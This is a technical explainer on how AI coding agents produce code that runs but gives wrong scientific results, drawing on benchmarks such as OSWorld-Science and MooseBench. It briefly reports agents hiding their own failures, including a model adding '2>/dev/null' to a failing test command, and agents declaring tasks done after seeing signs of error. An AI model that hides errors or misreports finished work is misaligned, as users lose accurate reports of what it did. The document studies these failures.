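Leaving a default unstated is arguably acceptable, because the default is documented and the developers had a reason for it. For example, pandas applies the sample correction to standard deviations by default, and NumPy does not. In *Standard Deviation (std)*, a message to NumPy's mailing list, Molden (2014) defended both choices: pandas is for data analysis and should match statistical software, while NumPy is a lower-level library for many calculations that don't need the correction. Agents also can't ask about every default. Even a `sort_values` call that ranks products can leave six arguments at their defaults, and a user would soon tire of questions about them.

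The other answer is that the user asked for a correct result and relied on the agent to know which choices matter. The agent would have reported 2.0 if it had used NumPy, and the user didn't choose the library either. Experts often leave such choices unstated. Holbrook and colleagues didn't tell the models which variant of a formula for the forces between atoms to use, because researchers in the field normally treat that as implicit knowledge, but they still counted a wrong variant as an error.

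The better test is whether the request or the data settle the choice. CompMat-Bench grades roughly this way. It checks the value that will take effect, whether the agent wrote it or left it to the default, and only for settings that are decisive for the original study's claim. For example, a magnetism setting counts only if the material is magnetic. By this test, leaving out the van der Waals correction is an error even if nobody mentioned it, because the bilayer requires it. Reporting 2.138 is not an error, because the request gives no reason to prefer either divisor. It would be wrong if the user had added that the numbers were the scores of everyone in a class and asked how much that class varied.

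Experts sometimes disagree about which method suits the data. The R user who discovered that Welch's test was the default thought it could be badly biased and recommended the equal-variance test instead. An agent can't settle that dispute, but it can write `equal_var=True` in the code and name the test in its answer. Human researchers leave out such details too. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced published simulations for their benchmark, some results differed from the published values, mostly because the papers hadn't reported all the inputs.

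## Results written to the wrong place or in the wrong format

An agent that calls the right function with the right arguments still has to find the result. A library can return a new object, change the object passed to it, fill in a field of a larger object, or write a file to the current folder or to one set by the library. An agent that looks in the wrong place may find something that resembles the result. Even a result in the right place can have its rows in an unexpected order or too few digits.

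### Returned copies and changed originals

Suppose the table of products also has a column of supplier prices, and the user wants a public file without it. An agent might write:

```python
prices.drop(columns="supplier_price")
prices.to_csv("public_prices.csv")
```

According to the pandas documentation, `drop` returns a table and changes the original only if the caller sets `inplace=True`. The first line therefore creates the right table, but Python discards it because nothing stores it. The second line saves the original, including the supplier prices. Neither line raises an error, and the file has a row for every product.

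The opposite mistake is to store the `None` that `drop` returns with `inplace=True`. This usually raises an error when later code tries to use the result as a table.

Some code relies on a change to one object also reaching another. These lines are meant to correct the first price in the table:

```python
column = prices["price"]
column.iloc[0] = 100
```

Before version 3.0, the second line could change `prices` as well as `column`, though pandas' *Migration Guides* describe the exact behavior as hard to predict. Since 3.0, it changes only `column`, so a program that then saves `prices` saves the old price. According to the pandas release announcement, version 3.0 also removed `SettingWithCopyWarning`, which warned about changes that might affect only a copy.

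A one-line version, `prices["price"][prices["price"] > 100] = 100`, does produce a warning in 3.0. The warning is called `ChainedAssignmentError`, but it doesn't stop the program.

### Two fields with the same name

OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluids, divides space into small cells and calculates quantities such as pressure for each one. PyVista, a Python library for 3D data, can load the results. PyVista's *OpenFOAMReader* lists a setting, `cell_to_point_creation`, that controls whether the reader also uses the cell values to calculate values at the cells' corners, called points. According to Debian's *openfoam.py*, a copy of a PyVista example, it does so by default. The loaded object then has arrays for the same quantity in both `cell_data` and `point_data`.

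If three cells in a row have the values 10, 20 and 30, and each of the four points along the row gets the average of the cells that touch it, the points have the values 10, 15, 25 and 30. An agent that needs the cell values but reads `point_data` gets numbers that look plausible because they are in the right range. If the script writes all four values, the extra row reveals the mistake. But if the script pairs the values with the three cell centres using Python's `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list, the output has the expected three rows, with the values 10, 15 and 25.

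### Unexpected folders and stale files

The line `ranked.to_csv("ranked.csv")` saves a file in the current folder, which is normally the folder where the program started, not the script's folder. An agent can lose track of the current folder, as GPT-5 did when it built a website outside its repository.

Other libraries save results under a default folder. Ultralytics publishes software for YOLO models, which find objects in images. According to its *Configuration* page, the `project` argument sets where a training run saves its results, but a relative path goes under `runs_dir/<task>`. An agent that sets `project="results"` and looks for a `results` folder next to its script may find nothing, or an older folder with that name.

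Course material from the Université de Montpellier gives `runs/detect/train` as the location of the results, which is correct for a first run with the default settings. By default, a later run creates a new numbered folder instead of overwriting the existing one, so an agent that remembers `runs/detect/train` will read the first model's results. The argument `save_dir` keeps the location constant, but consecutive runs then share one folder. If the second run stops early, files from the first may still be there.

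An agent can mistake a stale file, one left by an earlier run, for new output. Suppose a script wrote `ranked.csv` yesterday. Today the agent edits the script, and the new version fails before saving the table. The error should alert the agent, but agents sometimes hide their own errors. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Anthropic's Haiku model added `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, to a failing test command in 16 of 38 runs. An agent that misses the error and opens `ranked.csv` gets yesterday's table, with the right name, columns and number of rows.

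*CLI-Anything* (2026), a paper on giving agents command-line access to desktop programs, recommends checking the output file instead of trusting the exit status, because a program can exit successfully without producing anything useful. Checking only that the file exists can miss this failure if an old file is already there. Deleting the old file before the run makes the check fail if the program doesn't write a new one there.

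The same problem affects files that a program is supposed to read. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents on operating scientific software. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to install an extension for QuPath, which analyses microscope images of tissue. It guessed the folder, created it and copied the file there, but QuPath never registered the extension. At step 19, the agent opened the menu and saw that the new command was missing. It then spent 79 steps repeating the installation and restarting the program before checking the menu for the last time, and it never produced a result.

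### Right file, wrong format

Rows can end up in the wrong order when a script combines two tables by position. This line is meant to add prices in euros to the original table, using the sorted table `ranked`:

```python
prices["price_eur"] = ranked["price"].to_numpy() * 0.9
```

pandas normally matches values to rows by their labels, but `to_numpy()` removes the labels. The first product in the original table therefore gets the highest price, the second gets the next highest, and so on. The new column has the right length and the right total.

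A column name can also be misleading. In one *OSWorld-Science* task, the agent must find the number of X-ray photons from a quasar, a very bright galactic core. It counts the photons in a small circle around the quasar and subtracts the background, estimated from a surrounding ring. If the agent doesn't mark the ring as background, the software lists the raw counts, 1427 for the circle and 265 for the ring, under the heading `NET_COUNTS`. GPT-5.6 Luna assumed the background had already been subtracted and answered 1427. GPT-5.6 Sol saw the same table but treated the numbers as raw counts. The ring has 128 times the area of the circle, so the net count is 1427 − 265/128 = 1424.93, well within the tolerance of 0.5 counts around the reference.

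Columns of positions raise a similar problem. Kassis and colleagues give the example of BED files, which list stretches of DNA and number positions from 0. An agent that assumes numbering from 1 gets every start position wrong by one. An agent skill can record such conventions and which file holds each result.

Missing values can turn into ordinary text. Before pandas 3.0, `prices["price"].astype(str)` converted a missing price to the text "nan", so a count of missing values in the converted column returned zero. Version 3.0 preserves missing values, so a line written for the old behavior to remove rows containing the text "nan" now removes nothing. Version 3.0 also changed the default type of text columns from `object` to `str`, so a script that finds text columns by testing for `object` may skip all of them.

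Simulation results often cover many moments in time, and a program may load the wrong one. pyemsi, a Python library for viewing simulation results, selects the first time step by default, so an agent that wants the final state has to select it. In the example in pyemsi's *active_time_value*, the first time step is 0.01 and the last is 0.1. Selecting a time step may have no effect, because the method for doing so is a "silent no-op" for files whose reader doesn't support time steps, according to pyemsi's *set_active_time_value()*.

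OpenFOAM saves the results for each output time in a folder named after that time. A script that sorts these names as text and takes the last one will choose 900 over 1000, because "9" comes after "1". Both folders hold results for the same cells, so the output has the same number of rows either way.

### Lost precision

Air pressure at sea level is about 101,325 pascals. Suppose a simulation gives pressures of 101325.37 and 101325.12 at two points, and the user wants the difference between them. The answer depends on how many significant digits the program wrote to the file:

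| Digits kept | First pressure | Second pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101325.37 | 101325.12 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 101325.4 | 101325.1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 101325 | 101325 | 0 |

With six digits, each pressure is off by less than 0.0004%, so both would pass a comparison with a reference value at a tolerance of 0.1%. But the difference between them is lost, and writing the rounded numbers with more digits can't restore it.

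OpenFOAM writes numbers in text files to six digits by default. CFD Direct's *What are the settings in the OpenFOAM controlDict file?* and OpenFOAM's *Time and data input/output control*, the guides to two distributions of the program, both give this value for the setting `writePrecision`. A sample settings file for OpenFOAM v2606 also sets it to 6. Santos (2013), a moderator on the forum CFD Online, pointed a user whose numbers were missing digits to the same setting.

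### Lossy exports in OSWorld-Science

*OSWorld-Science* shows how such losses happen in an appendix analysis of 14 OpenFOAM tasks, such as simulating flow through a pipe or around a cylinder. Twelve models tried each task once, for a total of 168 runs of at most 100 steps each. Each task supplied a coarse and a fine mesh (two ways of dividing the same space into cells), and the agent had to simulate the flow on both and save the values at the cell centres in two CSV files.

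The grader applied four tests:

1. The files have the right format, every row matches a cell, and the values have at least eight significant digits.
2. The values are a finished solution. The grader restarts its own solver from them and checks that they stay put.
3. Physical quantities calculated from the values agree with a reference and converge between the two meshes.
4. The agent took no shortcuts, such as estimating one mesh's values from the other's.

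A run that passed all four scored 1, and any other run scored 0.0625 for each test it passed. Seventy-seven runs scored 1. The researchers read the remaining 91 and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| At least one mesh never reached a solver iteration | 49 |
| The agent submitted a substitute for the simulation | 4 |
| A setting contradicted the task | 20 |
| The setup was correct but the solution was unfinished | 7 |
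| The agent had the solution but failed to export it | 5 |
| The export degraded a correct solution | 6 |

The five runs that failed to export a solution left a file missing or empty, because the export program crashed or never ran, or because the agent overwrote its own work. The six lossy exports produced complete files with degraded values. All six agents built their files from the output of `foamToVTK`, which converts OpenFOAM results to another format. In five of these runs, the converted values had only six digits. In the sixth, point values overwrote the cell values of the same name.

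The converter doesn't always cause a failure, since some successful agents also ran it but then took their values from elsewhere. To test the diagnoses, the researchers reran agents' cases with a single change, such as letting the solver finish or printing 12 digits. With that change, 12 of the 18 runs in the last three rows of the table got a full score.

One of the lossy exports came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to simulate flow through a channel at an average speed of 17.54519653746177. The solver matched this speed to at least 14 digits, and the agent had set `writePrecision` to 16. But `foamToVTK -ascii` prints six digits regardless of that setting. The agent checked the line count, array lengths and column names, which were all correct. It also calculated the average speed from its exported values and got 17.5451975721, which differs from the required speed in the eighth digit. It declared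 the task done anyway, with 59 steps left, and scored 0.125.

The researchers isolated the cause using GPT-5.6 Terra's run on the same task. Its case scored 1 when they printed the values with 12 digits and 0.125 when they printed them with six. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the converted file used single precision, which stores about seven digits. The model read OpenFOAM's original files instead and passed all four tests.

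The channel run failed the first two tests but passed the third, so the rounded values still gave acceptable physical quantities. An engineer could have used the files for those quantities, but not to restart the simulation or to subtract nearly equal pressures.

### Why row counts didn't catch the errors

In 31 of the 91 failed runs, the agent ended the run itself, with a median of 66 steps unused. In 18 of those 31, it declared the task done without detecting the error. Twelve of the 18 had a wrong setting, and the other six had the lossy exports.

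The agents in these runs relied on row counts and file shapes to check their output. The number of rows depends on the mesh, so it is the same whether values have six digits or sixteen, and whether or not the solver used the right equations. Three agents put their settings in a block called `SIMPLEC`, which the solver never reads. The solver still produces one value per cell without those settings.

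Structural checks did catch missing data in two runs. One agent counted the lines in its CSV file and found only one, and another noticed that its files contained only headers. Both fixed the problem and passed. A value check caught an error in a third run, where Kimi K3 printed the pressure at a reference point on both meshes and found that the fine simulation was using the wrong cell as its reference. It reran that simulation and exported the new result at step 96 of 100. The file it had exported earlier would have scored 0.

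In 8 of the 25 failed runs that delivered both files, the agent had already seen signs of the error on the screen before it said it was done. These signs included rows with six digits, rows from time 0, and large residuals, which measure how far the solver is from a finished solution.

### From screenshots to text

These agents worked from screenshots, whereas a coding agent receives a command's output as text. After each action, most of them got only a new screenshot, the last five screenshots and their own replies. This caused some failures that a coding agent would probably avoid. Three agents lost a long script to a syntax error they never saw, because the harness didn't return error messages. Kimi K3's harness did return them, but in one run the agent printed a settings file six times and its small terminal window showed the faulty line only twice.

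The share of runs that failed for each reason therefore doesn't apply to coding agents, and the shares are also rough because each model ran each task only once. The strongest models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 13, and neither produced a lossy export.

The lossy exports themselves are more relevant to coding agents, since the agents mostly worked in a terminal. They used shell commands or similar in 66% of their OpenFOAM steps and mouse actions in 29%. `foamToVTK -ascii` also prints six digits when a coding agent runs it, and a row count won't detect the lost precision.

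Agents don't always act on the text they receive, either. In the materials-science benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents ran a chain of simulation programs and read their text output. In nine runs, the output of one program, Wannier90, showed an anomaly, but the agent went on to the next calculation without correcting the settings.

Many benchmarks would also miss a lossy export. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested agents on several sets of OpenFOAM tasks, and only one set, FoamBench, compares the simulated velocities and pressures with reference values.

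## How often code that runs gives wrong numbers

Three language models wrote simulation files for the same requests, and 41% to 60% of the files that ran solved a different problem from the one requested. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* using MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 requests with correct files written by experts. The files are for MOOSE, an open-source program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow and the deformation of metal.

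### A simulation as a list of terms

A MOOSE input file describes an equation piece by piece. Each block of text adds one term, and MOOSE looks for the solution that makes the terms add up to zero:

terms inside the object + terms on its boundary = 0

The blocks for terms inside the object have the name "kernels". One MooseBench request describes a substance spreading through a square with sides of one metre. Its diffusivity *D*, which sets how fast it spreads, is 0.1 m²/s. The concentration *c* stays at zero on the left edge, the substance enters through the right edge at 1 mole per square metre per second, and nothing crosses the top or bottom. The square starts empty and the simulation covers two seconds. The equation is ∂*c*/∂*t* − *D*∇²*c* = 0, and a file for it could contain these blocks:

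```
[Kernels]
  [change_over_time]
    type = TimeDerivative
    variable = c
  []
  [spreading]
    type = MatDiffusion
    variable = c
    diffusivity = D
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [left_edge]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = c
    boundary = left
    value = 0
  []
  [right_edge]
    type = NeumannBC
    variable = c
    boundary = right
    value = 1
  []
[]
```

The two kernels supply the two terms of the equation, and another part of the file sets `D` to 0.1. The top and bottom edges need no block, because by default nothing crosses a boundary without one.

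Suppose a model writes `Diffusion` instead of `MatDiffusion` and leaves out the diffusivity line. `Diffusion` is a real kernel for the same kind of term, but it has no coefficient, so the substance spreads as if *D* were 1. After two seconds, the concentration at the right edge is 0.99 moles per cubic metre instead of 5.04. MOOSE converges in both cases, which shows only that it solved the equation in the file.

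Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with five faulty files, each of which differs from the request in one place. In one of them, a substance spreads through a rectangle with a round hole in the middle. The request says that nothing crosses the wall of the hole, so the file needs no block for it. The faulty version makes the wall absorb the substance, which takes a single extra boundary condition:

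```
  [hole]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = c
    boundary = hole
    value = 0
  []
```

The run finishes and produces smooth, plausible results for the wrong problem. The other four files leave out a source of the substance, use the same diffusivity everywhere, solve for the steady state instead of the change over time, or start from the wrong concentrations.

### How many files solved the wrong problem

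In the main experiment, each model wrote a file in a single call, with no chance to run it. The requests described the physics in an engineer's terms and named no MOOSE blocks. A file counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, started solving before its first error, or reported no error within two seconds. These criteria are lenient, but the results were similar for the 272 files that ran to completion. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of those files differed from the experts' version.

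In a second experiment, each model wrote its own specification of the problem, listing the terms, conditions and values, and then wrote the file. An ordinary program corrected some of the block types and parameter names before MOOSE ran it. The OpenAI models had their reasoning switched off in both experiments.

| Model | Experiment | Ran (of 220) | Definite error | Not fully checkable | Passed every check |
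|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request only | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Request only | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Request only | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own specification | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Own specification | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Own specification | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Own specification | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
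| GPT-6.1 Terra | Own specification | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

The percentages are shares of the files that ran. They could be too low, since some files that the researchers couldn't fully check may also be wrong. If all of those files were wrong, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 would be 59%. The second experiment also included two small Qwen3 models, but only 17 of their 440 files ran.

Of the 180 wrong files in the first experiment, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. The prompt included an instruction to copy every number from the request and never substitute 1.0 or another default. Only seven of the 180 had the right physics but covered the wrong region or time span.

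### How far off the results were

A wrong equation can still give the right answer. When water flows steadily through uniform rock between two fixed pressures, for example, the pressure at each point doesn't depend on how permeable the rock is, although the flow rate does. Song and colleagues therefore ran the models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with those from the experts' files at fixed points. Their measure of error was

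‖*u* − *u*_ref‖ / ‖*u*_ref‖,

the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference solution. A result of zero everywhere has an error of 1, and one with the sign reversed has an error of 2.

Of the 294 files, 120 ran to completion and gave a comparable solution. The solution was off by more than 1% in 56 of the 63 files with a definite error, but in only 6 of the 48 that passed every check. The median numerical error was 1.93 in the first group and 0.00004 in the second. Across both groups, 62 of 111 simulations were off by more than 1%.

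One file with a definite error set the diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. It still gave the right answer because the concentration was the same everywhere, so diffusion had no effect. The check wrongly flagged another file because it described a stretched bar with an equivalent equation that the check didn't recognise. Two files that passed every check were off by about 100%. Their equations were right, but they divided space too coarsely to capture a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick. The experts' files did the same, so the reference solutions for those two cases were also unreliable.

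### Reading the equations without running the file

Song and colleagues' checking program, which they call a verifier, uses no language model and never runs MOOSE. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up each kernel and boundary condition in a table that gives the corresponding mathematical term.
2. It traces each coefficient to the place in the file that sets its value.
3. It puts the result in a standard form, for example by adding together two diffusion terms with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06.
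4. It compares each item with the reference and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

The third step is needed because two files can look different but describe the same equation. To test the verifier on such cases, the researchers made 962 harmless changes to the experts' files, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two. The verifier's result never changed, but a plain comparison of blocks and values would have flagged 742 of the changes.

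They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier flagged 1,286 and accepted none. For the other 27, it reported that it couldn't reconstruct or check the relevant item. When the researchers ran a sample of the changes in MOOSE, none of the 77 harmless ones altered the solution, while 75 of the 80 comparable harmful ones did.

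The verifier reads both files with the same table, so it can miss a mistake in the table. It doesn't check whether the grid is fine enough, and it flags a correct file as wrong if the file uses different units.

It also depends on the experts' files, which contained silent errors too. In MOOSE, a positive reaction coefficient means that the reaction uses up the substance. The researchers found the sign reversed in 38 terms across 34 of the 220 reference files (15%) and corrected them before computing the published results. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a human expert would get a whole file wrong on the first try, but these errors suggest that people also get the conventions wrong.

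### Repairs based on a wrong specification

The second experiment also tested whether the verifier could help a model fix its file. Outside a benchmark there is no expert file to compare with, so the verifier used the specification the model had written. Each model got one repair attempt, with one of three kinds of feedback: an instruction to review the file, MOOSE's log from the run, or the verifier's report. The score was the weighted share of checks that the repaired file satisfied, from 0 to 1.

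GPT-6 Sol did 0.024 better with the report than with the plain instruction, but GPT-5.4 did 0.037 worse and GPT-6 Luna did 0.048 worse. The worse results were usually caused by a mistake in the specification. The report showed a mismatch between the file and the specification, and the model changed correct code to match the specification. For GPT-5.4 mini, this happened in 28 of the 35 files that got worse after a report.

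To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the specifications in stages and repeated the repairs. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

| Share of specification errors corrected | Told to review the file | Given the verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All | 0.826 | 0.864 |

Both columns used the same corrected specification, but the plain review hardly improved. GPT-5.4 evidently had trouble finding where its own file differed from a specification it could read.

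Feedback from MOOSE's log, the kind a coding agent normally gets, changed the OpenAI models' scores by only −0.019 to +0.017. Letting an agent run its files may therefore do little to help it correct wrong equations.

### Not knowing MOOSE or misreading the request

A model can produce a wrong coefficient because it misinterpreted the request, or because it interpreted the request correctly but chose the wrong block. Song and colleagues' data show that both happen, but not what share of the errors each causes, because they sorted the errors by type, not cause.

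Misreading the request looks common. GPT-5.4 wrote a specification for each request before writing any MOOSE code, and 162 of the 220 specifications contained at least one correctable error. Some of these may still be library errors, because the instructions asked for coefficients in MOOSE's sign convention. A model could understand the physics and get the sign wrong, as the experts did.

One of the published reports also shows an error with MOOSE itself. GPT-5.4 specified a diffusion coefficient of 30 for temperature, but the file it then wrote has a coefficient of 1. A kernel without a coefficient, like `Diffusion` in the earlier example, would produce this mismatch.

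A rougher estimate comes from a version of the repair experiment in which the models received the experts' specification:

| Model | First file | Right specification, plain review | Right specification, verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

Misreading explains only part of the problem, because otherwise the right specification should have brought the scores close to 1. Even with the verifier's report, the models closed only 34% to 56% of the gap. Ignorance of MOOSE doesn't account for all of the rest, which includes items that the verifier couldn't check and errors that a second attempt might have fixed. The scores also cover files that didn't run.

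*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) examined the same question by making the library easier to use. It tests models on 645 physics and engineering problems with three simulation libraries. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a working program skeleton and had to fill in only the equation, conditions and numerical settings, its pass rate rose from 54.1% to 56.3% with DOLFINx and by about three points with each of the other two libraries. Routine library code therefore accounts for few of the failures. But the model still had to write the equation in the library's notation, where a mistake like `Diffusion` would occur.

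A more direct test would be to give models the MOOSE documentation and count the errors that disappear, but Song and colleagues didn't try this. Their models also answered each request only once, so the study can't distinguish mistakes a model makes every time from occasional ones. It does show that files that run under these conditions are often wrong, and that the errors usually matter.

### Loud and silent errors in quantum programs

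Better models make fewer of the mistakes that stop a program, which could leave wrong numbers as the main kind of failure. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) report such a shift in programs for quantum computers in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*. They tested five models on five types of problem from physics, chemistry and optimisation, using a conventional program to calculate the right answers. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem and saw the output of its failed program before trying again.

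The paper gives the causes of failure as percentages for each type of problem. The approximate totals below come from converting those percentages to counts and adding them up. "Library error" combines wrong calls with missing or incompatible packages.

| Model | Failed attempts | Library error | Wrong number | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,983 | 260 | 130 | 320 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3,019 | 1,360 | 680 | 280 |
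| gpt-oss-120b | 2,794 | 1,120 | 520 | 700 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2,592 | 1,190 | 1,080 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,562 | 140 | 560 | 680 |

GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, made far fewer library errors than three of the others. DeepSeek also made few, but only because most of its programs failed earlier, usually from explanations mixed into the code. Wrong numbers were GPT-5.2's most common failure in four of the five problem types. Over all five types, though, it ran out of time more often than it gave a wrong number, and Qwen3-Coder-480B gave about twice as many wrong numbers as GPT-5.2.

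The share of failures that are wrong numbers can mislead. In the chemistry problem, where the task is to calculate the energy of a hydrogen molecule, wrong numbers made up 87% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's failures and 91% of GPT-5.2's, but the counts were about 620 and 39. In a harder problem from particle physics, GPT-5.2 gave about 480 wrong numbers, roughly twice as many as any other model. Its programs seldom crashed on that problem, so more of them produced a number.

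Baresi and colleagues classified failures by their error messages, so the "library error" column contains only loud errors. A program that ran with a wrong default would count as a wrong number. Part of the apparent shift away from library errors could therefore be a shift from loud ones to silent ones.

Other benchmarks also find that weaker models tend to fail earlier. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, nearly all of the weakest systems' failures were programs that didn't run, while inaccurate results made up 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's outcomes with the library Firedrake. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) found many import errors in weaker models' programs. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, more often wrote code that nearly worked but triggered warnings about outdated functions.

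### Whether silent errors are falling

On recent tasks, the strongest models make fewer silent errors than weaker models of the same generation, but silent errors are still a large share of their failures. The clearest figures come from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which tested six models on 17 programming tasks in structural mechanics. Unlike the models in MooseBench, these models worked as coding agents. Each made 170 attempts, split between two harnesses.

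| Model | Correct | Submitted wrong code | Submitted nothing | Wrong code as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 145 | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 134 | 26 | 10 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 107 | 37 | 26 | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 68 | 5 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 59 | 17 | 78% |

The two strongest models made far fewer wrong submissions, but the share of failures that were wrong submissions follows no clear trend. Some of the wrong programs may have crashed on the researchers' test inputs, so the counts are an upper limit on silent errors. The tasks also came with detailed specifications and asked for the calculations themselves, so misremembered library calls probably caused few of the errors.

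The newest models in the study, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote correct code 87.1% and 82.4% of the time when given one attempt without running it. When one model wrote the code and the other tested it, they submitted wrong code in 6 or 10 of 85 attempts, depending on which model wrote it. The study didn't test either model as a single agent.

*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) counted silent errors separately from crashes in data pipelines, which are programs that update a table whenever new records arrive. Eleven models wrote pipelines for 40 tasks, and nearly all the pipelines worked when Kothari ran them once on tidy data. Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice or in the wrong order. Pipelines that had passed the first test silently produced a wrong table 7.0% of the time when written by GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.7% of the time when written by Claude Opus 5. For the other nine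 models, the rate was between 35% and 79%.

These errors come from failing to anticipate messy data, not from forgetting a library function. A silent error rate can also fall without the code getting much better. In the study, a warning about the hazards cut Claude Sonnet 5's silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, and its overall failure rate only fell from 51.0% to 44.0%. The warning still helped, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong number.

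When strong models fail, crashes can be rare. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests repairs to scientific software, attributes 58 of Claude Opus 5's errors to scientific mistakes and only 4 to problems with running the code. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary chatbot conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% with newer models, but in most of the remaining failures, the user still gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

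MooseBench is the main evidence against a steady decline in these errors. When working from its own specification, GPT-5.4 wrote 75 files that ran but contained a definite error, and GPT-6 Sol wrote 97. More of GPT-6 Sol's files ran than GPT-5.4's, but slightly fewer passed every check. GPT-6.1 Terra wrote only 40 files that ran with such an error, and 75 of its files passed every check, compared with 37 of GPT-6 Sol's. All three models had their reasoning switched off, so the comparison may not hold in normal use.

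## Checking calls before the code runs

A tool can catch some mistakes in a library call by comparing the call with the installed library, without running the program. It can check whether the function exists and whether the arguments fit its signature and have the right types. Each call in the table below contains one mistake. `sm` is an imaginary library with the smoothing function from an earlier example, which accepts any argument name and ignores unsupported ones. In the last call, the values are a sample from a larger population, so NumPy's default divisor is wrong.

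| Call | Mistake | Signature binding | Type checker | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pd.read_exel("prices.xlsx")` | Invented function | Error: no such function | Error: no such function | Blocks the name after `read_ex` |
| `pd.read_csv("prices.csv", separator=";")` | Unknown argument | Error: unexpected argument | Error: arguments don't fit | Blocks the name after `sep` |
| `sm.smooth(values, win=3)` | Swallowed argument | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if its rules allow extra names |
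| `np.std(values)` | Unsuitable default | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The first two calls would also stop the program if they ran, but checking them early still helps because a trial run may never reach them. The last two calls would run and give a wrong number.

### Binding a call to its signature

Python's `inspect` module can match arguments to a signature without calling the function:

```python
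signature = inspect.signature(pd.read_csv)
signature.bind("prices.csv", separator=";")
```

1. Python looks up `read_csv` in the installed copy of pandas. With `pd.read_exel`, it would stop here with an error.
2. `signature()` reads the function's signature.
3. `bind()` assigns each argument to a parameter, following the rules of a real call.
4. If an argument fits no parameter, or a required argument is missing, `bind()` raises a `TypeError`. Otherwise it returns a record of which parameter received which value.

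Here `separator` fits no parameter, because pandas calls this argument `sep`.

The call to `sm.smooth` passes, but the record lists `win` under `options`, the parameter that collects unknown names. A tool could flag every argument in `options`, but it would also raise false alarms because many libraries accept valid settings this way.

For `np.std(values)`, the record of the call's arguments leaves out the default divisor setting, `ddof=0`. According to Python's documentation, `apply_defaults()` adds it. An agent could then print the record before running the line, but it would still have to realise that a sample needs `ddof=1`.

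`bind()` also ignores types. *PEP 362* (Cannon, Seo and colleagues, 2006), the proposal behind Python's signature objects, includes a short program that adds a type check when a function is called. If a function declares that its second argument must be text, the program accepts `test(10, '1')` and rejects `test(10, 1)`. It skips arguments that have no declared type.

*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that does a simpler check, covering functions' names but not their signatures. The tool imports each library, lists its functions and compares the list with the calls in the code. The researchers ran it on 200 snippets that GPT-5 had written for five Python libraries, 161 of them faulty. It found 141 of the faulty snippets (87.6%), raised no false alarms and took less than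 0.2 seconds for the whole set. Nearly all the faults were misspelt functions or missing imports, which the tool was designed to find, so its success rate doesn't apply to other mistakes.

The tool also replaced each unknown name with the most similar real one, which can turn a visible error into a silent one. When the code contained `np.arrya` but the task required the mean, the tool wrote `np.array`, which runs but returns the numbers themselves instead of their mean.

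*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a similar tool that checks the names in generated Android code against the official documentation. In a preliminary test, the tool detected invented names better than a language model acting as judge.

### Type checkers

To check `prices.sort_value()`, a tool has to work out from an earlier line that `prices` is a pandas table. A type checker does this by following each value through the program. It then compares every call with the types that the library declares, either in its own code or in separate files called stubs.

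The type checker mypy reports missing functions, wrong argument names, wrong numbers of arguments and wrong types, according to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*. If a library has no type information, mypy reports that it is skipping the library and then accepts almost any use of that library. Type information can also come from a separate stub package, which may describe a different version of the library from the one installed.

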